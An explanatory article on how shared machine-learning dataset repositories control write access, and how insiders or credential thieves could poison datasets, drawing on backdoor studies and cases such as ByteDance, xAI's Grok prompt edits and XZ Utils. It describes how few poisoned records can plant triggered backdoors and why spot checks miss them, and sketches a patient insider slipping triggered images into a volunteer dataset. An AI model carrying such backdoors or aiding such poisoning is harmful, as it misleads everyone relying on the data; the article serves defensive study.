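# Insider threats and credential spoofing in machine-learning dataset repositories

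## How shared dataset repositories decide who may change the data

Developers of machine-learning systems get much of their training data from dataset repositories, online services where people publish, update and download datasets. Hugging Face and Kaggle are two of the best known, and many researchers also use the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer usually requests a dataset by name and receives whatever files are stored under that name at the time. Anyone who can change those files can therefore change what other people's models learn, possibly long after those people checked the data and decided to trust it.

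Insider threats and credential spoofing are two broad ways to abuse this arrangement. An insider is a person with legitimate permission to change a dataset or the systems that hold it. Credential spoofing means posing as someone else by using stolen credentials, a re-registered name or a look-alike name. The main worry in both cases is data poisoning, which means altering data so that a model trained on it, or an analysis that relies on it, goes wrong in the way the attacker wants. How far an attacker could get depends a good deal on administrative rules about who may write to a dataset and which version of it other people download.

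### From upload to training run

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a site that holds models, datasets and small applications. It puts the number of datasets at 1.5 million in one place and at over 500,000 public ones in another, so the count is rough. A publisher creates and names a repository, which is a folder that keeps its own history. The repository's full address puts a namespace before that name. In `nyu-mll/glue`, for instance, the namespace `nyu-mll` is the account of a research group at New York University, and `glue` is the dataset, a collection of language tests. The namespace is the only part of the address that identifies who published the data.

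The contributor then uploads the files. Hugging Face's *Share a dataset to the Hub* describes two methods, dragging files into a browser page and calling a function from a Python program. Both end in a commit, a saved set of changes with a short message from the person who made it. Every commit leaves the dataset in a new state, or revision, identified by a commit hash, which is a string of letters and digits. Corrections work the same way: someone fixes a label and commits the change. They can do this without programming in the browser editor that Hugging Face offers (as of December 2025 for CSV files, a plain table format), by switching on edit mode, overwriting some cells and clicking a button to commit.

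A user can load a dataset with one line of code, a call to the function `load_dataset`. According to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, this function works out the file format, downloads the files unless the machine already has a copy, converts them into a table and returns the table to the user's program. It can also stream the data, reading rows from the Hub as training proceeds without keeping a local copy. By default it uses the repository's "main" branch, the line of revisions treated as current.

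Pinning means downloading one fixed revision of a dataset instead of whatever is newest under its name. Users can request a revision through a setting called `revision`, which accepts a branch name, a tag (a readable label such as "v1.0") or a commit hash. Only the hash really pins the data, because a branch changes with every commit, and a person with write access can delete a tag and attach the same label to different data. The example in Hugging Face's *Load* sets `revision` to "main", which gives the same data as leaving it empty, so the presence of the setting in code doesn't prove that the data is pinned. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains the difference for models, describing the revision as what the caller asked for and the commit hash as the exact, unchangeable state to which that request leads.

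Pinning a dataset to a revision works only if the repository keeps earlier versions. The Hub also offers storage buckets for files that people overwrite often, which Hugging Face describes as mutable and unversioned. The function that loads datasets from versioned repositories can also read from buckets. A team that trains from a bucket cannot retrieve an earlier revision, so if somebody overwrites a file, the team can compare it only with its own copy.

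### Who can write to a dataset

Personal repositories have the simplest rule. The owner is the only user who can change one, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. Universities and companies tend to publish through an organisation instead, a shared namespace with several members, and there the answer depends on each member's role. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* sets out four:

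| Role | What the member may change |
|---|---|
| Read | Nothing |
| Contributor | Repositories that the member created |
| Write | Every repository in the organisation's namespace, including renaming and deleting |
| Admin | The same as write, plus the organisation's profile and its list of members |

The write role lets a member change every repository an organisation owns, whatever it contains. A student given this role to upload one small dataset for a research group can therefore alter every dataset the group has published. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, criticised this as a breach of least privilege, the security principle that people should hold only the permissions their work requires. Their copy of the Hub's repositories dates from August 2022. They were studying models, but the criticism also applies to datasets because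 the role covers both.

Hugging Face partly addresses the criticism. The contributor role fits the student's case exactly, if the admin assigns it. Organisations on paid plans can also sort their repositories into resource groups. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, a repository can belong to only one such group, and a member with the write role in that group can change only the repositories in it. An admin can undo much of this restriction by turning on auto-join, which adds every member of the organisation to a group with a role the admin chooses. If that role is "write", every member can change the group's repositories. Organisations without a paid plan have only the four roles.

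Programs also need permission to change a repository, and they can get it from a write token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it make changes as the token's owner. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token only allows downloads. A write token can change every repository that its owner can, including those of any organisation where the owner has the write role. A fine-grained token works only on the resources its owner picks. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use and fine-grained tokens for anything in production, because a leak then does less harm. By default, though, organisations accept the broader types, and admins can require fine-grained tokens only on paid plans. Anyone who finds a leaked token can cancel it through a public interface, without any rights over the account, and the owner receives an email.

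A broad role combined with a broad token is riskier than either alone. If the student from the research group stores a write token in a notebook so that a script can upload new rows overnight, anyone who copies the token can rewrite all of the group's datasets. The group's other members may not know that the token exists.

Many publishers rebuild and upload their datasets with scripts that run on a service such as GitHub whenever someone changes the code. These scripts used to need a stored token. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that, since 8 June 2026, they can publish models and datasets without one. The service confirms the script's identity at the start of each run, and the Hub issues a token that expires soon afterwards. The change removes a secret that could leak, but it also moves part of the decision about who may change the data to another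 company's site. Someone who can edit the script on GitHub may be able to publish a new revision without having a role on Hugging Face.

Outsiders can also propose changes to a repository by opening a pull request, which someone with write access can then merge, or accept into the main branch. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* presents the feature as a way to let others improve a repository, and owners can switch it off. On most code-hosting sites, an outsider works in a copy of the repository under a separate account. The Hub instead puts the contributor's changes in a special side branch inside the original repository, according to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*. People who download the dataset do not receive that branch unless they ask for it, so an unmerged proposal does not change the data they get by default.

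Whether a harmful change enters the dataset then depends on how carefully the owner reads the proposal before merging it. The Hub displays the changes in a "Files changed" tab, and Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* gives commands for comparing and merging from a terminal, including one that merges without asking for confirmation. A reviewer can easily follow a corrected sentence in the documentation, but changes to data are harder to check. Hugging Face recommends compressing text files before upload, and comparing two versions of a compressed file shows little more than that the file has changed. To see which rows differ, a reviewer has to unpack both versions and compare them with separate tools.

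Finally, whoever administers the platform's servers has the technical means, in principle, to alter the data on them. Staff also edit datasets openly. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for a dataset under the account Skylion007 includes three commits from accounts with a staff badge. One made the dataset streamable, and another converted the sizes in its documentation to different units. Two of the three commits have numbers like those of pull requests, so the owner may well have approved them; the third has none. All three look like housekeeping, but they show that a dataset's history can contain changes by people outside the publisher's own group, and that a user who relies on the namespace is also relying on the platform's employees.

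### GitHub, Kaggle and Zenodo

GitHub's *Pull requests* describes two ways of collaborating. In the fork-and-pull model, an outsider copies the repository, changes the copy and asks the owner to accept the changes. In the shared-repository model, several collaborators have write access to one repository. GitHub also lets owners require a second person's approval before any change to an important branch. Where owners turn this rule on, it is a direct check on insiders, because one person's write access is no longer enough to change what users download.

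On Kaggle, Google's data-science site, a dataset's owner can give collaborators permission to edit it. Kaggle numbers the versions of each dataset and serves the latest unless the user requests another. Someone who loads a dataset by name faces much the same risk as on Hugging Face.

Zenodo, the research archive operated by the physics laboratory CERN, treats a published version as a finished record and gives it a permanent identifier called a DOI. An author who wants to change the files ordinarily publishes a new version with its own DOI, and the old version stays available. Citing a particular version's DOI therefore pins the citation to that version. Zenodo also issues one DOI for all versions together, which can catch people out because it leads to the newest. This approach suits a dataset that accompanies a paper but would be inconvenient for one that grows every night, which is probably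 one reason machine-learning developers gravitate to services where the data can change.

### Routes to an altered dataset

A maintainer who turns malicious and a thief with that maintainer's write token have the same permissions on the Hub. They can change the same files, and their commits appear under the same account. Insiders and spoofers are clearly distinct in law but hard to tell apart in the logs. The difference is that the maintainer was entitled to access and the thief was not, which a permission system cannot check once the credentials are valid.

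For people who download data, a more useful distinction is whether the alteration happens at the address they already use. Malicious insiders and thieves with stolen credentials both change the data at that address. The address can also fall into someone else's hands if a publisher gives up or renames an account and another person registers the old name. Old code that still asks for that name may then receive the new owner's files. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse the old name of a renamed repository, because the automatic redirect from the old address to the new one then stops working. In all of these cases, the victim makes no mistake when downloading the data, since neither the code nor the address in it has changed.

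An attacker who uses a look-alike name needs no permission over the original dataset because he leaves it unchanged. He publishes an altered copy at an address that resembles the real one and waits for people to choose it by mistake. Existing users are safe from this attack because their code already contains the right address.

Pinning protects a team against later changes at an address it already trusts, whoever makes them. It does not protect against a look-alike, because the user will pin the wrong dataset. To avoid a look-alike, users need to know whether the namespace belongs to the publisher it seems to belong to, and they have often had little evidence to go on. Hugging Face lets an organisation verify itself by proving that it controls a web domain, but when Jiang and colleagues counted, only 199 of 6,243 organisations, about 3%, had done so. The figure is several years old, and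 adoption may have risen since. At the time, users could infer almost nothing from a missing verification mark, because nearly every honest organisation lacked one too. The researchers also interviewed 12 practitioners, most of whom took a model's popularity as a sign that others trusted it. Popularity is a reasonable guide to which dataset is the original, but it does not show whether someone has recently changed that dataset.

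One person with the write role on a popular dataset can affect a large number of models. Jiang and colleagues tried to count how many models on the Hub depended on the most popular dataset, but their paper gives conflicting totals, from about 1,200 to more than 6,800.

### Two teams and 250 changed rows

In a hypothetical case, a university lab publishes 200,000 film reviews, half labeled positive and half negative, as one compressed CSV file in its namespace on the Hub. Teams at two companies retrain a classifier on the data every few months, each time on a newly rented machine. Team A's code loads the dataset by name, while Team B's code also specifies the commit hash of the revision the team examined in March. In April, a maintainer at the lab who has the write role changes 250 labels from negative to positive and commits the file with the message "fix formatting". Both teams retrain in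 May.

| | Team A, by name | Team B, pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Data in March | Original | Original |
| Data in May | 250 labels differ | Original |
| Code in May | Same as in March | Same as in March |
| Number of rows and columns in May | Same as in March | Same as in March |
| Warning in May | None | None |

Team A downloads the altered file without error and has little reason to suspect it. The loading function runs what Hugging Face calls basic checks by default, and the file passes them because it is intact and has the expected number of rows. The 250 altered labels are only one in 800, but some poisoning experiments have needed no more records than that.

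Somebody at Team A would probably not spot the change by looking at the data. The dataset's page on the Hub has a table that, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, shows 100 rows at a time, with a small graph of the distribution above each column. If the altered rows are spread randomly through the file, a page of 100 has about a 12% chance of containing at least one. The reader would then have to recognise that the label was changed on purpose, when other labels in the dataset are surely wrong by accident. The share of positive reviews has gone from 50% to 50.125%, a difference too small to see in the graph. The chance of spotting the change is lower still for some datasets over 5GB, where Hugging Face's *Data Studio* offers a preview of only the first 100 rows.

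Team A could detect the change by comparing the data with the March version. If it had recorded the commit hash in March, it would see in May that the hash is different, and a competent engineer could in a few minutes download both revisions and list the rows that differ. If it kept no record and no copy, the only trace left is the commit history on the Hub, where it would find an April entry about formatting. Members of Team A may also disagree about what the data contains, because someone working offline uses the copy their computer stored earlier. A colleague's old laptop can hold the March labels while the rented machine trains on the April ones.

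Team B trains on the original labels, so this change doesn't affect it. The team also doesn't know about the change, because pinned code gives no notice of newer revisions. If the maintainer had been honest and the 250 labels really had been wrong, Team B would have kept training on the errors while Team A received the correction automatically. Pinning also doesn't guarantee that the March revision is sound. If the tampering had happened in February, Team B would have pinned the altered data and kept using it until it changed the pin. When the team eventually moves its pin forward to get the lab's newer reviews, it will also get the 250 altered labels unless somebody compares the two revisions first.

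The maintainer can also make the comparison harder by using the Hub's function for squashing a history, which merges many commits into one. In the forum thread *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?* a reply describes it as a method for power users and adds that repositories are meant to keep their history. People do use it for ordinary reasons. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one branch of a dataset that its own staff maintain consists of a single squashed commit. If the lab's maintainer did the same, Team A would no longer be able to find the April entry in the history. Team B might be the first to notice, because its code requests a revision that is no longer in the history, and the download may fail. An engineer in a hurry would probably fix the failure by deleting the hash from the code.

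Suppose one of the teams finds the 250 labels and asks who changed them. The history shows the maintainer's name, but a thief using the maintainer's token would have left the same name. Someone else who can commit to the repository could also have put the maintainer's name on the commit if the project does not use digital signatures, as Jiang and colleagues pointed out. To find out whether the maintainer made the change, the lab would need records of sign-ins and token use, which the two companies that trained on the data cannot access.

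## How few altered records matter, and how hard they are to find

The figure of 250 altered rows comes from an experiment with language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The number stayed about the same for larger models trained on far more text. Earlier studies had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make very large datasets hard to poison.

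### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the standard amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

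Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text had then visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

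The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or one token in about 620,000. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the clean documents contain nothing that conflicts with the backdoor.

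A second set of experiments tested fine-tuning, which is closer to how people use datasets from a repository. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to shape its behavior. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The researchers found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

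The damage also depends on which records are altered. If the maintainer in the earlier example picked the 250 film reviews at random, the classifier would probably be about as good as before. The danger is greater if the altered records have something in common. If all 250 reviews mentioned the same actor, for instance, the classifier might learn to treat that name as praise. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

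The researchers also poisoned their own training data rather than a shared dataset. Developers who download a shared dataset often filter it or train on only part of it. If a developer keeps a random tenth of the documents, about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones will remain, well below the 100 that failed.

### Safety training and more complicated backdoors

Companies train a language model further before they release it, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of that training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to measure, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

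Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the 2025 experiment, so the two results are not fully independent. The backdoor targeted agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and made them run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them several rounds of clean training, including safety training.

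The backdoor survived. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in an agent's work, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. But 0.1% of this text was about half a million documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, still ten times the 250 in the earlier experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, and that result comes from a single training run.

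Some backdoors therefore outlast clean training, but the figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the 2025 result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex backdoor in a leading model. However, larger models may be more vulnerable, since success rose with model size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tried, and commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

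### False medical facts

An attacker may want a model to repeat false information to anyone who asks, without needing a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by planting medical misinformation in training data. According to the technology site TechSpot, they worked with modified versions of The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced some of the material on them with false text written by GPT-3.5. They then reduced the amount of misinformation step by step. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information.

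Models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes, so the increase in harmful answers is more informative than the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, puts that increase at 4.8%, which is modest but worrying in a system that advises patients. According to TechSpot, further tuning after training did not repair the damage.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. This assumes that the attacker needs a constant share of the data, which seems to conflict with the finding of a constant number. Both could be right, because a false claim about a drug has to compete with true ones, and The Pile had over 14 million references to the 60 topics, whereas a rare trigger has little competition. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable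 Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the overall loss of model quality grew with the share of poisoned text. The constant number therefore seems safest to apply to backdoors with distinctive triggers.

### Checking rows at random

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who slips 250 poisoned images into a hospital's training set of a million. The resulting system misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients and, by the paper's estimate, nobody finds out for years. The proportions in this example are useful for calculating what a spot check can achieve.

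Suppose a dataset has *N* rows, an attacker has altered *k* of them, and somebody reads *n* rows at random. The chance of missing every altered row is roughly (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. If 250 rows in a million are altered and the reader checks 1,000, this is 0.99975 to the power of 1,000, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of seeing at least one altered row. To raise that to 95%, the reader has to check about 12,000 rows, which will contain three altered ones on average.

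| Records in the dataset | Records to read for a 95% chance of meeting one of 250 altered ones |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 120 |
| 200,000 | About 2,400 |
| 1 million | About 12,000 |
| 155 million | About 1.8 million |

The bottom row is roughly the size of the 13-billion-parameter model's training set, if the set's other documents were as long as the poisoned ones. The attacker does the same amount of work in every row, but a larger dataset takes more work to read.

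A reader may also see an altered row without recognising it. At 30 seconds a row, 12,000 rows take 100 hours to read. If the reader recognises only one altered row in ten, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 120,000 rows and 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Honest errors will also outnumber the altered rows. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident, the 12,000 rows will contain about 120 such errors and only three altered rows. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

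Software can check every row, but only for the signs of tampering it is built to detect. *TraceGuard* (2026) identifies adaptation as the central difficulty, since an attacker can design poisoned samples that lack the features a detector uses. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can get past filters even in tests where the defender knows the attack's method and target.

### Comparing the data with an earlier revision

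These methods may be all that a user has for a new dataset, but a user who holds a trusted earlier revision of an existing dataset can do much better. The user computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the row changes, for every row in both revisions and lists the rows whose hashes appear in only one of them. For the film reviews, this finds exactly the 250 altered rows, without relying on chance. Checking them at 30 seconds each takes about two hours.

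The comparison also makes the rows easier to judge because it shows each old value beside the new one. A positive label on a lukewarm review could be an ordinary mistake. But a reader who sees that a commit described as "fix formatting" changed 250 labels from negative to positive has reason to ask why, even if they know nothing about backdoors.

Additions are harder to check, because a new row has no earlier version. Suppose the lab adds 10,000 reviews in one night and 250 of them are poisoned. Comparing versions of the dataset narrows the search to those 10,000, and a random check of about 120 has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. A patient insider could instead add five poisoned reviews a night for 50 nights. Checking 120 of each night's 10,000 new reviews would then have about a 6% chance of finding a poisoned one on any given night. Over all 50 nights, the chance of finding at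 least one would rise to 95%, but by then the team might have trained a model on most of the poisoned reviews.

An attacker can also hide a few meaningful changes among many trivial ones. If a commit alters the spacing in every row, every hash changes and the list of changed rows contains the whole dataset. The user then has to remove the trivial differences from both revisions before comparing them. This is routine for plain text and labels but harder for images, because resaving an image at a different quality changes the file without visibly changing the picture.

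The method requires an earlier copy, which the Hub may not have if the data sits in a storage bucket or the maintainer has squashed the history. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy or, if the dataset is too large, a list of row hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million rows take up about 32 megabytes. The hashes show which rows have changed, but not what those rows used to contain.

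The earlier copy also has to be trustworthy. *SAGE* (2026) discusses automated defences that compare suspect data with a small set of verified examples, and cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which five of these defences collapsed when poison made up less than 1% of the verified set. Comparing revisions is less fragile because it still finds every change made after the earlier revision, but it misses any alterations that revision already contained.

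Usually, though, the obstacle is simply that nobody makes the comparison.

### Looking for the damage in the trained model

Ordinary tests of a trained model are a poor way to catch altered records that a developer missed in the data. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean one. The models with false medical knowledge matched clean models on all five medical benchmarks.

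In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has others to compare them with, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing power.

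Neither is very reassuring about large language models, which Reese and colleagues call an unsolved security challenge. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. The methods the programme tried can reduce the threat, but the developer can't be sure the model is clean afterwards. Developers can avoid that problem by retraining on an earlier revision, if they have one and can afford to.

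Another option is to check the model's answers without changing the model. Alber and colleagues built a tool that compares medical statements with a database of established relationships between medical terms. NYU Langone, the hospital system where part of the team works, reports that the tool caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, which means about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The approach suits medicine because such a database exists, but there is no equivalent for checking whether a film review is really positive.

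Even when a tester finds a trigger, it may not be evidence of an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses without any tampering, for example by learning to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows also show grass. To tell an accident from sabotage, an investigator has to find out which rows in the training data produced the association and who put them there. TrojAI excluded the search for poisoned records because many organisations that use a model never see its training data.

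## Trusted developers who cause harm: ByteDance, xAI and XZ Utils

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an insider poisoning a public machine-learning dataset. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) urge governments and companies to take tampering with AI systems much more seriously. Their one real-world example involves an outsider who needed no access to the developer's systems. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

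Insiders have destroyed training data, though. In March 2026 a Beijing court sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for deleting 89 terabytes of his employer's files, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (Sing Tao Headline, 2026). The files included training material that the company's games department had collected over several years. About a month before the deletion, the engineer's department had moved to other servers and told staff they would lose access to the old ones, but his old password still worked. Maintenance staff noticed the deletion after 17 hours. The engineer said he had thought the files were useless. Investigators concluded that he wanted the storage space to run an acquaintance's models on the company's machines.

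That data was private, and the engineer deleted it instead of altering it. Altered labels are harder to detect than missing files because they don't stop a training run. The three best-documented cases of insiders changing something other people relied on involve training code, a chatbot's instructions and a piece of free software.

### ByteDance: an intern and a team's training runs

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, responded to rumours on Chinese social media by confirming that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. The company said the interference had not affected its online services or any other commercial project (TechNode, 2024). A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, describes an internal notice issued on 5 November. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated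 resources, and in June and July 2024 wrote and tampered with code to attack a research project's training runs, which wasted computing resources.

The rumours went further. Posts described by Fortune (2024) claimed that the intern had planted code across a group of machines with GPUs (the chips used for training), caused up to $10 million in damage and sat through meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". Press reports relayed by 聯合新聞網 claimed that the training results fluctuated and that ByteDance's engineers could not find the cause. ByteDance said the claims of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses in the millions were exaggerated. It has not confirmed that its engineers were unable to find the cause.

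ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which Insurance Journal (2024) described as an unusual sum to seek from an intern. A person inside the company told the Chinese press that it sued because the intern kept denying the attack and blaming another intern. A Bloomberg article, summarised in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, made the outcome public in October 2026. The court found a breach of contract and ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the claim, and to forfeit all wages from the internship. The former intern told Bloomberg that the offence was shutting down another intern's running program to free computing power for other researchers, and admitted that this was wrong.

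ByteDance and its former intern give quite different accounts, and the court's finding of breach of contract is consistent with both. The decision is enough to conclude that the intern misused access to a shared system, but not that the intern secretly rewrote training code over several weeks. Nobody has reported that any dataset was changed.

On a dataset repository, the equivalent of the company's version of events would be a lab member with the write role corrupting a colleague's data out of resentment. If he scrambles labels at random, models trained on them will do noticeably worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this model sabotage and consider it fairly easy to detect, since developers already track performance. Finding the cause may take much longer, because an engineer who sees erratic results will usually suspect the code first, then the machines, and only later the labels. The Hub would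 at least have kept a dated commit under the culprit's account, unless he squashed the history.

ByteDance also had the advantage of owning the machines and records and employing the people, so it could check who had run what and question the staff involved. A company that downloads a corrupted dataset from someone else's namespace sees the bad results but cannot investigate their cause in these ways.

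The equivalent of the former intern's version would be to delete a colleague's dataset or move it to an address that old code can't find. Users would know within the day, because their downloads would fail.

### xAI: edits to a chatbot's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed odd behaviour by its chatbot Grok on employees who had edited its system prompt without permission. Neither case involved training data.

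The first came in February, when users asked Grok to show its instructions and found one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied publicly that a recently hired employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. If he was right, one employee could change what Grok told everybody without a colleague's approval.

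On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as sport. xAI said in a statement the next day that someone had modified the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, telling Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, which broke company policy. xAI added that prompt changes were already subject to code review and that this person had circumvented it. The statement did not identify the person or explain how they did so.

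xAI announced three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on them. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the May edit was unauthorised, and the company had a reason to distance itself from the edit because Musk had often posted about the same subject. The new checks also dealt only with unapproved edits. In July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed an update to its own code rather than a rogue employee.

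An insider could do something comparable to a dataset by skipping review and adding a few hundred politically slanted answers to the fine-tuning examples. This would be much harder to trace than the prompt edit. One person can read a system prompt in a few minutes, while a fine-tuning dataset may have 100,000 rows. The edit also took effect at once, so xAI could match the strange answers to a change made a few hours earlier. Slanted training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, perhaps months later, and by then the developers will have changed many other things.

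Users might still notice the slant in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political bias easy to find, because a tester can ask about sensitive topics repeatedly. But they add that developers struggle to trace such a bias to particular training examples or remove it without making the model worse. xAI could undo its edit by restoring the old text, whereas a developer with slanted training data may have to find the slanted rows and retrain the model.

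### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and most Linux systems include its code. Lasse Collin had maintained it for many years, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and then kept sending useful ones.

In the spring of 2022, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over some control. Nobody has connected these accounts to real people, and researchers generally assume they were part of the plan. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and he mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and published a release in March 2023.

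In February 2024, more than two years after first contributing to the project, Jia Tan added a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way into a computer, not something a model has learned. The harmful code was hidden in files that looked like samples for testing how the program handled unusual or damaged input. Reviewers had no reason to expect such files to be readable. The script that activated the code was in the packages that Linux distributors downloaded but missing from the public code history. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

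The usual safeguards were of little use because the attacker was by then one of the people operating them. Jia Tan reviewed other people's changes and signed the new packages with a valid digital signature. Although the name was probably invented, the attacker was an insider because Collin had granted the permissions. The attacker had not stolen a password or impersonated an existing developer, so checking the account's credentials would have revealed nothing wrong.

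Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in late March 2024 while measuring small differences in the database's speed. He was trying to minimize other activity on his test machine when he noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logins also took about half a second longer than they should, and he remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced these problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. Freund said the discovery had depended on many coincidences.

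By then the first harmful release had been out for about five weeks. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two large Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. The distributors' habit of waiting before they adopt new software protected many machines, but only because someone found the problem during the wait.

A patient attacker could follow the same route into a volunteer dataset. He might spend a year correcting mislabeled images through pull requests and answering other users' questions, then accept write access when the tired owner offers it. He could then merge a batch of new images, a few hundred of which carry a trigger. This would probably take less skill than the XZ attack, which required writing and hiding working code for several kinds of system.

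Poisoning a dataset would also leave less for someone like Freund to notice. Software uses processor time and can cause errors when it runs on the victim's machine, whereas data doesn't run, and a poisoned image loads as fast as a clean one. The XZ attacker had to hide the code in files that were hard to read, but datasets already consist largely of such files because publishers compress them to save space.

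Freund found that the XZ packages contained a script that was absent from the public history, and a similar comparison could expose tampering in some datasets. If a publisher shares both a dataset and the program that builds it from its original sources, a user can run the program and compare the result with the published files. This would reveal rows that the program didn't produce. It won't help with labels that people entered by hand, or when the sources are already poisoned.

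### Motives and access

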